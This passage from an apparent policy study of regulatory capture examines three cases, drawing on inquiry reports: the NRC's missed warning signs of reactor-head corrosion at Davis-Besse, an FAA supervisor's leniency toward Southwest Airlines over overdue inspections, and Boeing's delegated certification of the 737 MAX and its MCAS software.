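A task force of NRC staff investigated the damage. Its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* of September 2002 traced the deposits through three refuelling outages. FirstEnergy's video from 1996 showed a light dusting of boric acid on the head, with some rust-coloured patches. In 1998 more of the deposits were red or brown. Both times the company removed some of the deposits and restarted the reactor. Joints above the head had a long history of leaking onto it, so the company had a harmless explanation for the deposits.

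Other signs appeared in the building around the reactor late in 1998. More water was leaking from unknown places, and boric acid was coating the air coolers and clogging the filters of the radiation monitors that help detect leaks. FirstEnergy blamed a relief valve, which it repaired in May 1999.

| Sign | Before mid-1998 | Late 1998 to May 1999 | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from unknown sources (limit: 1 gallon a minute) | About 0.06 or less | Up to 0.8 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
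| Cleaning of the air coolers | Seldom | 17 times | 11 times by May 2001 |
| Monitor filters | Changed monthly | Changed weekly, at times daily | Still clogging, now with rust as well |

The repair clearly fixed only part of the problem. A laboratory found that the rust particles were fine enough to have come from a very small steam leak.

The residents knew about all of this. They covered the leakage or its effects in five consecutive inspection reports from February to September 1999, but mostly described what the company was doing. According to GAO, NRC reports from that summer and autumn called the symptoms a "distraction to plant personnel". In the last of the five, the residents wrote that the source of the rust was still unknown and that FirstEnergy would search for it during the next outage.

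Their supervisor in the regional office noted the symptoms in his logbook for about three years and said he normally raised most such matters at the region's daily meeting. Most of the senior managers interviewed did not remember hearing about them. At headquarters, the official responsible for the plant's licence knew about the coolers but not the filters. In November 1999 headquarters relaxed the operating requirements for the radiation monitors without checking their condition.

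When the plant shut for refuelling in the spring of 2000, FirstEnergy's staff found about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits that had run out from the head. They recorded this in a condition report, the plant's form for logging a problem, and attached photographs. The senior resident knew there was boric acid on the head but did not follow it up or tell his supervisor. He later remembered white crystals and no sign of a large quantity.

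A company official said he had shown the photographs to one of the two resident inspectors. That inspector told GAO that he did not recall them but had no reason to doubt the official. He also said he would not have thought the condition significant. The other inspector said he might well have read the report and relied on the company's plan to clean the reactor head before restarting.

The company washed the head with hot water but left deposits near the centre. It took the cleaning equipment away after one day, and a manager later said that the schedule had influenced the decision to stop. The company announced in its newsletter that the cleaning had succeeded. Its auditors also praised the work, without having looked at the head or the video.

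An NRC inspector from outside the plant examined a weld on the head during the same outage and later recalled no unusual deposits. In February 2001 an NRC team checked how FirstEnergy dealt with its own problems. The team chose what to examine from a list of short summaries and did not pick the one about the 15 gallons, which gave neither the quantity nor the colour.

### Headquarters postpones the shutdown

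In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina revealed cracks running around several nozzles. Such cracks can make a nozzle break off. That August the NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until Davis-Besse's refuelling outage at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by the end of December, which would have been only the second such order in the agency's history. The NRC and FirstEnergy then agreed to a shutdown on 16 February, with extra precautions in the meantime.

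FirstEnergy told the NRC that some boric acid remained on the head, but its presentations did not describe the amount or colour. The NRC task force thought that full information might have led to the discovery of the corrosion a few months earlier. The NRC's own analysis considered the danger that a nozzle would fail, but not that a leak had corroded the head.

In December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General concluded that staff had allowed the delay largely out of concern for FirstEnergy's finances, according to the construction trade magazine ENR. The commissioners unanimously disagreed. Their chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that one of the Inspector General's five findings was partly correct and the others were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

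GAO could not judge whether the decision was reasonable, because the NRC had documented it poorly and had relied on guidance written for changes to a licence. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and that even this low estimate was above the level the NRC generally accepts. The staff had evidently considered more than the estimate, and they told the task force that they had also weighed the extra precautions and the short delay, about seven weeks. Concern for the company's costs may also have influenced them, but neither GAO nor the task force established that it did.

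NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, argues that the inspection vindicated the staff whose concerns the agency had set aside. The inspection confirmed the cracks and leaks they had predicted, but they had not foreseen the cavity. By late 2001 the reactor head had probably been corroding for years. Concern about FirstEnergy's costs could therefore explain why the plant ran for seven more weeks, but not why the NRC had overlooked the damage until then.

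### What the inquiries found about the residents

For about a year from November 1998, while the leakage rose to its peak, Davis-Besse had one resident inspector instead of two. The senior resident had moved to another site, and choosing a successor took months. The region then promoted the remaining resident, which left his old post vacant. In 1999 the NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant, compared with an average of 2,558 at the region's other single-reactor sites. An engineering post that supported the residents from the regional office was vacant during both the 1998 and 2000 outages. Three other plants in the region were in long shutdowns that took up much of the office's attention.

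The last two residents to arrive before the discovery were not yet certified when they started, though both were certified later. An uncertified inspector may inspect only limited areas, and the senior resident has to spend time training him. None of the inspectors the task force interviewed had been trained in boric acid corrosion or in the type of cracking that affected the nozzles.

The residents also did not ask important questions. The relief valve released steam, which carries much less boron than the reactor's water, so it was an unlikely source of so much acid. FirstEnergy had looked for leaks in the joints above the head in 1999 and found none, but many of its staff kept blaming those joints. No one from the NRC checked whether the company carried out the thorough search it had promised for 2000. The NRC task force found that by then the residents had most, if not all, of the information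 they needed to work out that the nozzles were leaking. Their regional managers never told them to pursue the question.

Senior NRC managers visit plants partly to judge whether the resident inspectors are still objective. None visited Davis-Besse in 1998, and none from the division that supervised the residents visited between July 1999 and February 2002. The NRC therefore had little first-hand evidence about the residents' objectivity.

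According to GAO, the Inspector General reported on the 2000 outage in October 2003 and identified poor communication as a primary cause. The regional manager whose staff oversaw the inspection of the reactor head said he had not known about the boric acid leakage, and that he might have sent inspectors to look into it if someone had asked.

### Was it capture?

The clearest sign of leniency is an inspection report from December 1998. FirstEnergy had planned a narrow repair to a leaking valve, and an NRC inspector had to press the company to check for corrosion under the insulation. The company then found a second leak, which ran three-quarters of the way around a joint. The report's conclusions praised FirstEnergy's efforts to minimise the leak and did not mention that the NRC had prompted them. This leniency is consistent with capture, as is the residents' readiness to accept the company's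 explanations without verifying them.

The senior resident inspector in 2000 had earlier investigated, alone, a case in which acid had dissolved nuts on a valve, and his work led to a formal violation in August 1999. He had looked at FirstEnergy's corrosion programme and its planned improvements, thought well of them, and assumed that the company would deal with the reactor head. The NRC never checked whether the improvements had worked. His confidence was misplaced, but it came at least in part from his own inspection, and the inquiries describe no friendship or hope of a job that might have influenced him.

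Lack of specialist knowledge explains more of the record. People who had no daily contact with the plant made the same mistake, including the visiting inspectors and the 2001 team. So did some of FirstEnergy's engineers, although the company had taught some of them what red-brown deposits meant. The visitors' mistake is limited evidence, because they saw the plant only briefly, while the residents had watched the signs accumulate. Still, the residents said they did not recognize the significance of the deposits, which is consistent with their training.

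Overload explains the inspectors' failure to pursue the leak better in 1999 than in 2000. In 1999 the NRC had one resident inspector at the plant and little over half the usual inspection hours, so it had few chances to investigate the leak as it grew. By the 2000 outage there were two residents again, and the senior one knew about the boric acid but judged it unimportant. GAO doubted that inspectors would have pursued the signs even if every post had been filled. Workload may still have made a wrong judgement more likely. The plant's staff wrote thousands of condition reports a year, and the NRC was introducing a new inspection programme in spring 2000. One resident believed that the new programme did not cover the clogged filters or the reactor head.

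A lack of legal power does little to explain the NRC's failure to act, because it could have acted once it knew where the water was coming from. The leakage was below the general limit of one gallon a minute, but the plant's licence conditions forbade any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary, which includes the nozzles.

The NRC also trusted FirstEnergy too much. The resident inspectors, the licensing officials at headquarters and nearly everyone the task force interviewed in the region had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. Because of that reputation, the NRC sent fewer inspectors and asked fewer questions, which made the agency less likely to discover that the reputation was undeserved. Daily contact with the plant cannot have been the main cause of this trust, because the licensing officials shared it, and those assigned since 1999 had not visited the plant until recently.

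The record therefore suggests that NRC staff failed to understand the signs, and that thin staffing and trust in the company's account made this worse. There is little evidence that the residents had come to identify with FirstEnergy, although the lack of management visits means that nobody was looking closely for it. A shorter tour would probably not have helped, because the NRC needed people who remembered the earlier deposits and knew what they meant. The senior resident's departure in 1998 had already left the plant short of an inspector, and headquarters assigned nine different licensing officials to it between 1990 and 2001.

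### What the NRC changed

The task force made 51 recommendations. Paperiello (2002), in *Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report*, accepted all but two on behalf of a group of senior managers. The task force wanted the NRC to measure how fully it staffed resident posts, set minimum staffing levels, insist on managers' visits, and plan for the effect on other plants when a troubled plant draws staff away. It also wanted inspectors trained in boric acid corrosion and nozzle cracking. None of its staffing recommendations concerned the length of a resident inspector's tour.

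GAO reported that by 2004 the NRC had improved its training and revised its guidance on inspecting how licensees handle problems, but had yet to complete more than half of the planned actions. In *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S*, Collins (2004) agreed on behalf of the staff that the NRC needed to get better at identifying such problems. In the Inspector General's reply, *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, Bell (2004) wrote that the staff had acknowledged an "institutional failure". The NRC now tracks staffing at its resident offices.

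The NRC rejected GAO's advice to develop a way to detect early signs that safety at a plant was deteriorating. It argued that such involvement in a licensee's operations would amount to managing the plant. GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to analyse data for changes in performance, which would not require telling licensees how to run their plants.

The task force had also criticised a gap of about two and a half years between inspections of how FirstEnergy handled its own problems. It thought an earlier inspection might have shown that the company's search for the leak was inadequate. In March 2026, the NRC adopted a three-year interval for these inspections, which is longer than the gap the task force had criticised.

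## An FAA supervisor and Southwest Airlines

In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told Douglas Gawadzinski, a supervisor at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that dozens of its aircraft were overdue for a check for cracks, and he let them keep carrying passengers. He understood the problem, unlike the inspectors at Davis-Besse, who saw warning signs and did not understand them. Two inspectors from his office, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, eventually took the matter to Congress. Their sworn testimony is in the record of the April 2008 hearing, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Critical Lapses in Federal Aviation Administration Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008).

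### One office for one airline

The FAA oversees Southwest through a certificate management office in Irving, Texas, which deals only with that airline. Its inspectors work with the same company for years, though they do not have desks at the airline as NRC residents do at their plants. Peters spent six and a half years in the office. The FAA had no procedure for rotating its supervisors.

Principal inspectors lead the work on maintenance, avionics and flight operations. Gawadzinski was the principal inspector for maintenance and supervised the other maintenance inspectors. One of them, Boutris, was responsible for the airline's Boeing 737-700s.

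When an inspector suspected a violation, FAA rules called for a letter of investigation, which could lead to a fine. Gawadzinski preferred to send a "letter of concern", which had no consequences and was not mentioned in the rules. Terry Lambert, an FAA manager who investigated the office, testified that at least five of 29 such letters should have been letters of investigation. A regional manager told Gawadzinski to stop sending letters of concern, but he continued.

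An airline could also avoid a fine by reporting its own violation under the FAA's voluntary disclosure programme, provided it stopped the violation at once and corrected the underlying cause. The FAA hoped to learn of problems its inspectors would otherwise miss, much as inspectors in the mines and nursing homes Braithwaite studied learned from safety directors who confided in them. But if the FAA forgives an airline that keeps breaking the same rule, the airline has little reason to stop.

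### Eight days in March

The overdue checks came from an airworthiness directive, a binding FAA order to deal with an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. It required airlines to inspect the fuselages of older Boeing 737s every 4,500 flights once an aircraft had made 35,000. The FAA had issued the directive because an Aloha Airlines 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in 1988, killing one person.

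Southwest discovered the missed inspections on 14 March 2007 and told Gawadzinski the next day. He should have made sure the aircraft stayed on the ground. Instead, he encouraged the airline to file a voluntary disclosure, which he accepted on 19 March. Southwest had stated on the form that the violation had ceased, but it kept flying some of the aircraft until 23 March.

The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership* (2008) reports that 46 aircraft made 1,451 flights in the eight days after Southwest first told the FAA about the violation, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. Several of the aircraft landed more than once at airports where the airline could have inspected them. When Southwest did inspect the aircraft, it found cracks in five. Witnesses at the hearing instead gave figures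 of 47 aircraft, 1,241 flights and cracks in six aircraft. The violation began long before Southwest disclosed it, and the Inspector General estimated that aircraft had flown in breach of the directive for up to nine months, carrying 6 million passengers.

On 20 March, Southwest disclosed that 70 other aircraft had missed a check of the rudder's backup hydraulic system. According to Boutris, those aircraft also kept flying for another ten days while the airline caught up on the checks.

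Boutris doubted that the first disclosure was voluntary. In late February he had told a Southwest manager that he would start examining aircraft records for compliance with airworthiness directives on 15 March. The airline reported the missed inspections to Gawadzinski on the day the examination was due to start. Boutris inferred that Southwest had checked its records because he was about to. If he was right, the airline avoided a penalty for something the FAA was likely to find anyway. Lambert described a clearer abuse, in which Gawadzinski had told an inspector to change his paperwork so that Southwest could "disclose" a problem the inspector had already found.

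The FAA did not propose a fine until March 2008, a year after the disclosure and after the House committee had begun to investigate. The proposed penalty was $10.2 million for about 60,000 flights, according to *New rule to improve FAA safety culture*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA). Southwest settled for $7.5 million in March 2009.

### The former colleague at the airline

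Southwest's manager for regulatory compliance, Paul Comeau, had been an FAA inspector who reported directly to Gawadzinski. He moved from one job to the other in two weeks. At Southwest he was the liaison with his old office, and he ran the airline's compliance with airworthiness directives and its voluntary disclosures. Gawadzinski was therefore judging disclosures from a man he had recently supervised. Gawadzinski could accept a disclosure and close the case without a second signature, so the office manager did not learn how serious the violation was.

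Boutris testified that Gawadzinski left him out and dealt directly with Comeau, even when the problem concerned the fleet Boutris was responsible for. Boutris believed that Southwest had hired Comeau for his connections. The Inspector General called the relationship between the office and the airline "overly collaborative", but did not mention any bribe or promise of a job to Gawadzinski.

Michael Mills, who managed the office, said that Gawadzinski, the supervisor, had come to consider strict enforcement outdated and to think that the FAA could not oversee airlines without their cooperation. That is close to identification, although he could have learned the same view from the FAA. In 2003 the agency had adopted a customer service initiative that defined its customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates and other services. The Inspector General thought that this definition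 had unintentionally damaged oversight. Boutris said that airlines constantly reminded inspectors that the airlines were the customer, and could use a feedback line to praise inspectors who went along with them.

The choice of inspector mattered a great deal in an inspection of how Southwest managed airworthiness directives, which the FAA had not carried out since 1999. Southwest managers asked Gawadzinski to take Boutris off the inspection, but Mills intervened and Boutris stayed. He had recorded about 20 deficiencies when the FAA removed him from his duties. Two colleagues then took over without using his notes. One recorded seven deficiencies, and the other, Larry Collamore, recorded none. Boutris may have been unusually severe, but Lambert's review substantiated the concerns he had raised about the office, and the region gave the inspection to an outside team.

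This is much stronger evidence of capture than anything from Davis-Besse. Gawadzinski knew about the violation, had the authority to stop it, and told investigators that he should have grounded the aircraft but chose not to. Southwest's attempt to choose its inspector is also partial evidence of the intent that Carpenter and Moss require. However, much of the detail comes from colleagues who had been in conflict with him for years, and he did not give his side at the hearing. The Daily Herald reported that the committee had not called him because investigations were continuing and it expected him to refuse to answer. But the FAA's internal reviews had found by April 2007 that he was complicit, so the evidence on this central point does not depend on his opponents.

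### What happened to the people who objected

Boutris had raised problems with Southwest's records since 2003. In late March 2007, after he reported the overdue aircraft to Mills, the FAA received an anonymous complaint against him. According to Mills, Gawadzinski said it came from a Southwest representative. The complaint was vague and nobody ever substantiated it, but the FAA took Boutris off oversight for five months while it investigated. A Southwest director also asked the FAA to keep him off the airline's property. Boutris got his job back after he sent his evidence to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that receives whistleblower disclosures.

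Mills had repeatedly asked the regional office for help with Gawadzinski. The region responded with audits, mediation and an agreement of cooperation for the office's managers to sign. In May 2007, days after Mills reported the missed rudder checks, the region removed him and Gawadzinski from the office. Mills became an assistant manager elsewhere in the FAA. Gawadzinski moved to the office that oversaw American Airlines, and the Inspector General found that the FAA never completely relieved him of oversight duties. For a time, the new manager let Collamore act in his old post.

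Peters testified that this manager had looked at a photograph of Peters's family and warned him not to jeopardise his career and that of his wife, who also worked for the FAA, by "trying to take down a couple of losers". Peters asked for a transfer and got it in October 2007. Lambert told the committee that a regional manager had ordered him to destroy the notes from his investigation.

Mills called Gawadzinski a "rogue inspector" who had protection at every turn, and most of the witnesses doubted that other offices were as bad. The committee's chairman, James Oberstar, blamed a systematic breakdown. Evidence supports both views. The Inspector General found that, at the time of the disclosure, FAA inspectors had not completed 21 key inspections of Southwest in at least five years. A weak national system could explain that even if the inspectors were not close to the airline. At Northwest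 Airlines, FAA managers had reassigned an experienced inspector to office duties after the airline complained about him. But Gawadzinski's decision in March 2007 was his own, and his superiors' treatment of Boutris and Mills made it safer for him to be lenient than for them to object.

### The dispute over rotation

In June 2008 the Inspector General recommended that the FAA periodically rotate its supervisory inspectors. The FAA declined. It did not think it practical to make inspectors and their families move regularly, and it objected to the cost. It estimated what it would spend each year if a third of the staff moved annually, so that everyone moved every three years:

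| Who would rotate | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Principal inspectors | $12 million |
| Principal inspectors and managers | $27 million |
| All flight inspectors | $129.3 million |

The Inspector General had proposed rotating only supervisors, so the largest figure was irrelevant. The FAA also assumed that anyone given a new assignment would have to move house. This was untrue in the Dallas area, because the office for American Airlines was in nearby Fort Worth. Gawadzinski, Peters and another supervisor all transferred to that office in 2007. The FAA's objection is stronger where it has only one such office within commuting distance.

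The Inspector General accepted the practical difficulties and asked for alternatives. The FAA could look for overly close relationships during its regular evaluations and reassign the inspectors involved, or give inspectors more training in integrity. The first alternative, like the NRC's checks on objectivity, depends on someone noticing and acting. The regional office had sent several teams to examine the Southwest office in the years before the disclosure, and Peters had told them about his concerns.

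A three-year rotation limit would have moved Gawadzinski by the end of 2006, before the events of March 2007, because he was already supervising Boutris by the end of 2003. The seven-year limit that the NRC was using at the time might not have. Even with rotation, his successor would have inherited a divided office, dealt with Comeau and reported to the same regional managers. Mills recommended rotating higher-level managers rather than inspectors, to break up a team that had become too willing to give in to outside influence. The FAA's estimate suggests that including managers would have more than doubled the cost of rotating principal inspectors alone.

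### Two years before speaking for an airline

The FAA readily accepted other advice. It required an office manager to approve each voluntary disclosure and make sure the airline had completed its remedy before the case was closed. It also agreed to a "cooling-off" period for inspectors who leave for an airline.

The resulting rule, the FAA's *Restrictions on Operators Employing Former Flight Standards Service Aviation Safety Inspectors* (2011), bars an airline from using a former inspector as its representative to the FAA for two years if that person was responsible for inspecting the airline or oversaw inspectors who were (AIN, *New Rule Restricts Hiring FAA Safety Inspectors*, 2011). It would have kept Comeau from acting as Southwest's liaison with his old office.

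The rule does not stop an inspector from joining the airline. An FAA legal interpretation confirms that a former inspector may work as a check pilot, who tests the competence of other pilots, because that job does not involve representing the airline to the agency. Southwest could still have hired Comeau within two weeks and had him manage its compliance, as long as he did not represent it to the FAA. The rule therefore limits former inspectors' influence on their old colleagues, but does little about serving inspectors' hope of a job at the airline.

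### The same office a decade later

Auditors returned to the Southwest office after a whistleblower's complaint and a fatal engine failure in 2018. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) describes a pattern much like the one in 2007. Southwest had been giving pilots wrong figures for the weight and balance of their aircraft. The FAA repeatedly accepted the airline's voluntary disclosures although the errors had not stopped. It also used the airline's own analysis to decide that only errors above 1,500 pounds needed reporting. Between March 2018 and July 2019, Southwest made more than 4,000 errors of at least 300 pounds.

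Southwest had also bought 88 used aircraft, mostly from foreign airlines. The FAA's private designees had approved 71 of them on the day Southwest submitted them, although approval normally takes three to four weeks. FAA inspectors later found undocumented repairs, but the agency let Southwest keep flying the aircraft while the airline checked them. Of the first 39 that Southwest examined thoroughly, 24 had repairs that were undocumented, unverifiable or below standard.

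The auditors attributed this mainly to poor guidance and to reliance on the airline's own assessments of risk. Since 2015 the FAA's national policy had also been to favour collaboration over enforcement. The office's deference to the airline's judgement does not prove that its staff were friends with the airline's, and its own inspectors had discovered the problems with the used aircraft. According to Fox News, Southwest "adamantly" rejected what it called unsubstantiated references to its safety culture.

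Direct evidence of personal closeness came in 2022 and concerned people well above the inspectors. The Office of Special Counsel (2022) reported to the President on an FAA investigation of its office's oversight of Southwest between 2018 and 2020. A division manager, who in practice ran the office, had been so personally involved with Southwest that inspectors doubted their authority to enforce the rules. Senior employees of the FAA and the airline also had personal relationships with each other, as did Southwest's chief executive and a former deputy head of the FAA. The investigators said these relationships created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

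The Department of Transportation's investigation report (2022) describes pressure within a committee that reviewed pilots' reports of their own mistakes. Representatives of the airline and the pilots' union usually wanted to accept a report, because doing so could spare the pilot from enforcement. The FAA's representative often felt outnumbered and gave in. Witnesses said the other members sometimes postponed a difficult case until a "more lenient" FAA representative was available. The investigators did not establish that FAA officials had systematically hidden serious incidents.

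The investigators found mismanagement despite high turnover among the office's managers and staff over the years, which suggests that rotating local supervisors would not be enough if their superiors remained close to the airline. A new team took over the office in June 2019. By September 2020 the error rate in Southwest's weight data had fallen below 0.5 percent, and it stayed there until at least July 2021. But one whistleblower maintained that people still in the office were giving in to the airline's demands. By July 2022 the FAA had chosen an outside firm to assess the office.

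## Boeing employees acting for the FAA on the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software forced the nose down because one faulty sensor gave it a false reading. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, but Boeing employees did most of the checking on the FAA's behalf. Unlike Gawadzinski, the FAA supervisor who was lenient with Southwest, they were insiders from the start at the company they checked.

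The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. The staff wanted to change the law, so their judgements call for some caution, but much of their evidence comes from internal Boeing and FAA documents.

### Who chose the people who signed

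Before a new type of aircraft can enter service, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules, and the FAA must verify this. Congress allows the agency to delegate much of the verification to qualified people in the private sector, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

Under the older system, the FAA appointed each designee itself. Some were independent consultants and others worked for the manufacturer, but each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who oversaw the work. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which was fully in place by 2009. Under the ODA, the FAA authorised a company, which set up a unit of its own employees to make findings for the agency. An experienced company such as Boeing could choose the unit's members with little FAA involvement. Boeing called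 these employees authorized representatives during the MAX programme, but the usual term today is unit members.

The new system also placed Boeing managers and advisers between the unit members and the FAA's engineers, partly so that the engineers would have fewer questions to answer. After the crashes, the FAA commissioned a panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine the certification. The panel found that Boeing's procedures prevented the "free communication of issues/concerns to the FAA".

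An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that the old designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed. The threat may have been weaker than the engineer remembered, since the FAA became concerned about one designee's work in 1997 but did not end his appointment until 2001. Manufacturers also paid many of the old designees, just as Boeing pays its unit members. The loss of direct contact with the FAA is clearer, because a designee with doubts about a design used to know someone there to call.

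Defenders of delegation usually argue that the manufacturer's engineers know the product best and that the government has too much work to do alone. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too. FAA officials also cited the safety record of US airlines, which had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. That record is weak evidence about ODA in particular, because many of the aircraft flying in those years were designed before the programme began.

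Boeing had about 1,500 unit members. The joint panel counted 45 employees in the FAA office that oversaw them, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General counted 42 employees in 2020 and, according to World of Aviation, 47 in a report the following year. On the panel's figures, there were about 60 unit members for each FAA engineer. Delegation is partly meant to keep the number of overseers low, so the ratio alone does not show that the office was too small. More worryingly, the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and some of them were new engineers with little experience judging whether an aircraft is safe.

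Delegation was supposed to cover familiar, low-risk designs and leave anything new or critical to the FAA. On the MAX, the FAA delegated more of the work to Boeing as certification went on, from 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft. These counts don't distinguish trivial tasks from vital ones, but the joint panel found that the delegated work included safety documents for the software that later caused the crashes. The FAA had at first kept those documents for its own review.

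In February 2017, a month before the MAX received its certificate, three unions representing FAA staff objected to the agency's plans to rely more on audits after certification. They wrote that it went against human nature to assume that a company with a large financial incentive would always judge its own compliance correctly. They also thought that an audit months or years later would probably miss an unsafe feature. The unions had an interest in keeping the work for their members, but problems with the MAX soon supported their objections.

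### How MCAS became dangerous

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position on the wing, and they tended to push the nose up in certain conditions. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which brought the nose down without a command from the pilot by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

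The first version of MCAS was for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only if the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the force of the manoeuvre were both high. It could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees.

On 1 November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond in four seconds. Boeing referred to the test repeatedly in internal documents but did not tell the FAA about it, and no rule required it to. At least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the result, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them passed it on.

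Boeing was competing with Airbus's new A320neo and wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. In spring 2013, a group of its employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. According to the record of their meeting, if they emphasised that it was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name only inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabiliser on the 737. They put the plan to a unit member, who agreed.

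The description was technically accurate, as the committee's staff concede, and Boeing did call MCAS new in some of the papers it gave the FAA. Boeing told the committee that its team had simply decided to keep using the name, but this omits the part of the decision about what to say externally. According to a timeline by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2020), which the committee's staff quote, Boeing presented the software as a change to speed trim that would activate only in limited conditions. The FAA's engineers therefore did not examine it in detail.

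The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time. In December 2015 a unit member asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept it.

On 30 March 2016 the two leaders of the MAX programme approved a much more powerful version of MCAS, because the aircraft did not handle as the rules required when close to a stall at low speed. MCAS could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. At low speed it no longer needed a forceful manoeuvre to activate, so one false reading from one sensor was enough to trigger it. It could also activate repeatedly. The chief project engineer, one of the two who approved the redesign, told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

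The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". A catastrophic rating would have prevented Boeing from letting MCAS depend on one sensor, because the rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe. Boeing based its rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly. The test pilot's ten seconds should have cast doubt on that assumption, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with all the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

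Hours after approving the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the manual for flight crews, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The FAA staff who gave permission did not know that MCAS had just become more powerful, although some of their colleagues soon did:

| FAA office | Its work on the MAX | When it learned of the redesign |
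|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training | After the first crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing Boeing's unit members and certification plans | After the first crash |
| Aircraft Certification Office in Seattle | Test flights | In 2016, through the tests |

Boeing should have updated its certification plans and told the oversight office about the change, but did not. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change but did not tell the other offices.

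One more chance to catch the problem came in June 2016, when a Boeing test pilot had trouble keeping the aircraft in trim because MCAS kept activating. A unit member asked whether airline pilots could counteract this and what would happen if the sensor gave false data. Boeing's engineers looked into it, concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The unit member did not take the matter to the FAA.

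### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight MCAS forced the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain's entry in the maintenance log did not mention this. The following morning a new crew, who had never heard of MCAS, countered it more than 20 times before they lost control and crashed into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

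On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings just after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in six minutes, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Pressure and silence inside Boeing

Boeing surveyed its employees acting for the FAA in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived undue pressure, meaning that the company interfered with their work for the FAA, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. The two leaders of the MAX programme told investigators that they knew of the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

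The FAA disagreed. In November 2018 it opened a formal action against Boeing over pressure on unit members, in a matter unrelated to the Lion Air crash. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA rejected the reply. The agency sent Boeing two more letters about possible pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020.

Pressure on unit members was therefore a problem at Boeing, but the survey does not show that it caused the failure over MCAS. The percentages cover unit members in general, and the silence of those who knew about MCAS can be explained without a threat. No rule required them to report a worry to the FAA, the normal route ran through Boeing's managers, and their colleagues had given them an answer. The two who asked about the sensor and the repeated activation did what a conscientious Boeing engineer would do by asking other Boeing engineers. The FAA needed them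 to do more, but neither it nor Boeing had made that clear.

The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing learned in 2017 that the warning did not work on most of the aircraft, yet kept delivering them without telling the airlines or the FAA. A unit member who knew about the problem also said nothing. This case is harder to excuse than the previous one because the warning was a required feature of the approved design, so a unit member's job included caring whether it worked.

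Withheld information explains more of the failure than pressure does. The FAA's training experts approved removing MCAS from the manual based on a version of the system that Boeing had already replaced. The committee's staff found it difficult to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive anyone. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge by admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived those training experts about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud the following year. Neither the admission nor the verdict shows how far up the company the intent to deceive went, but an FAA engineer who read only what Boeing sent would have reached the wrong conclusion regardless of intent.

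### Deference and ignorance at the FAA

The committee's staff describe the FAA's conduct as regulatory capture. Their best evidence is the cases where FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers, but none of those cases concerned MCAS.

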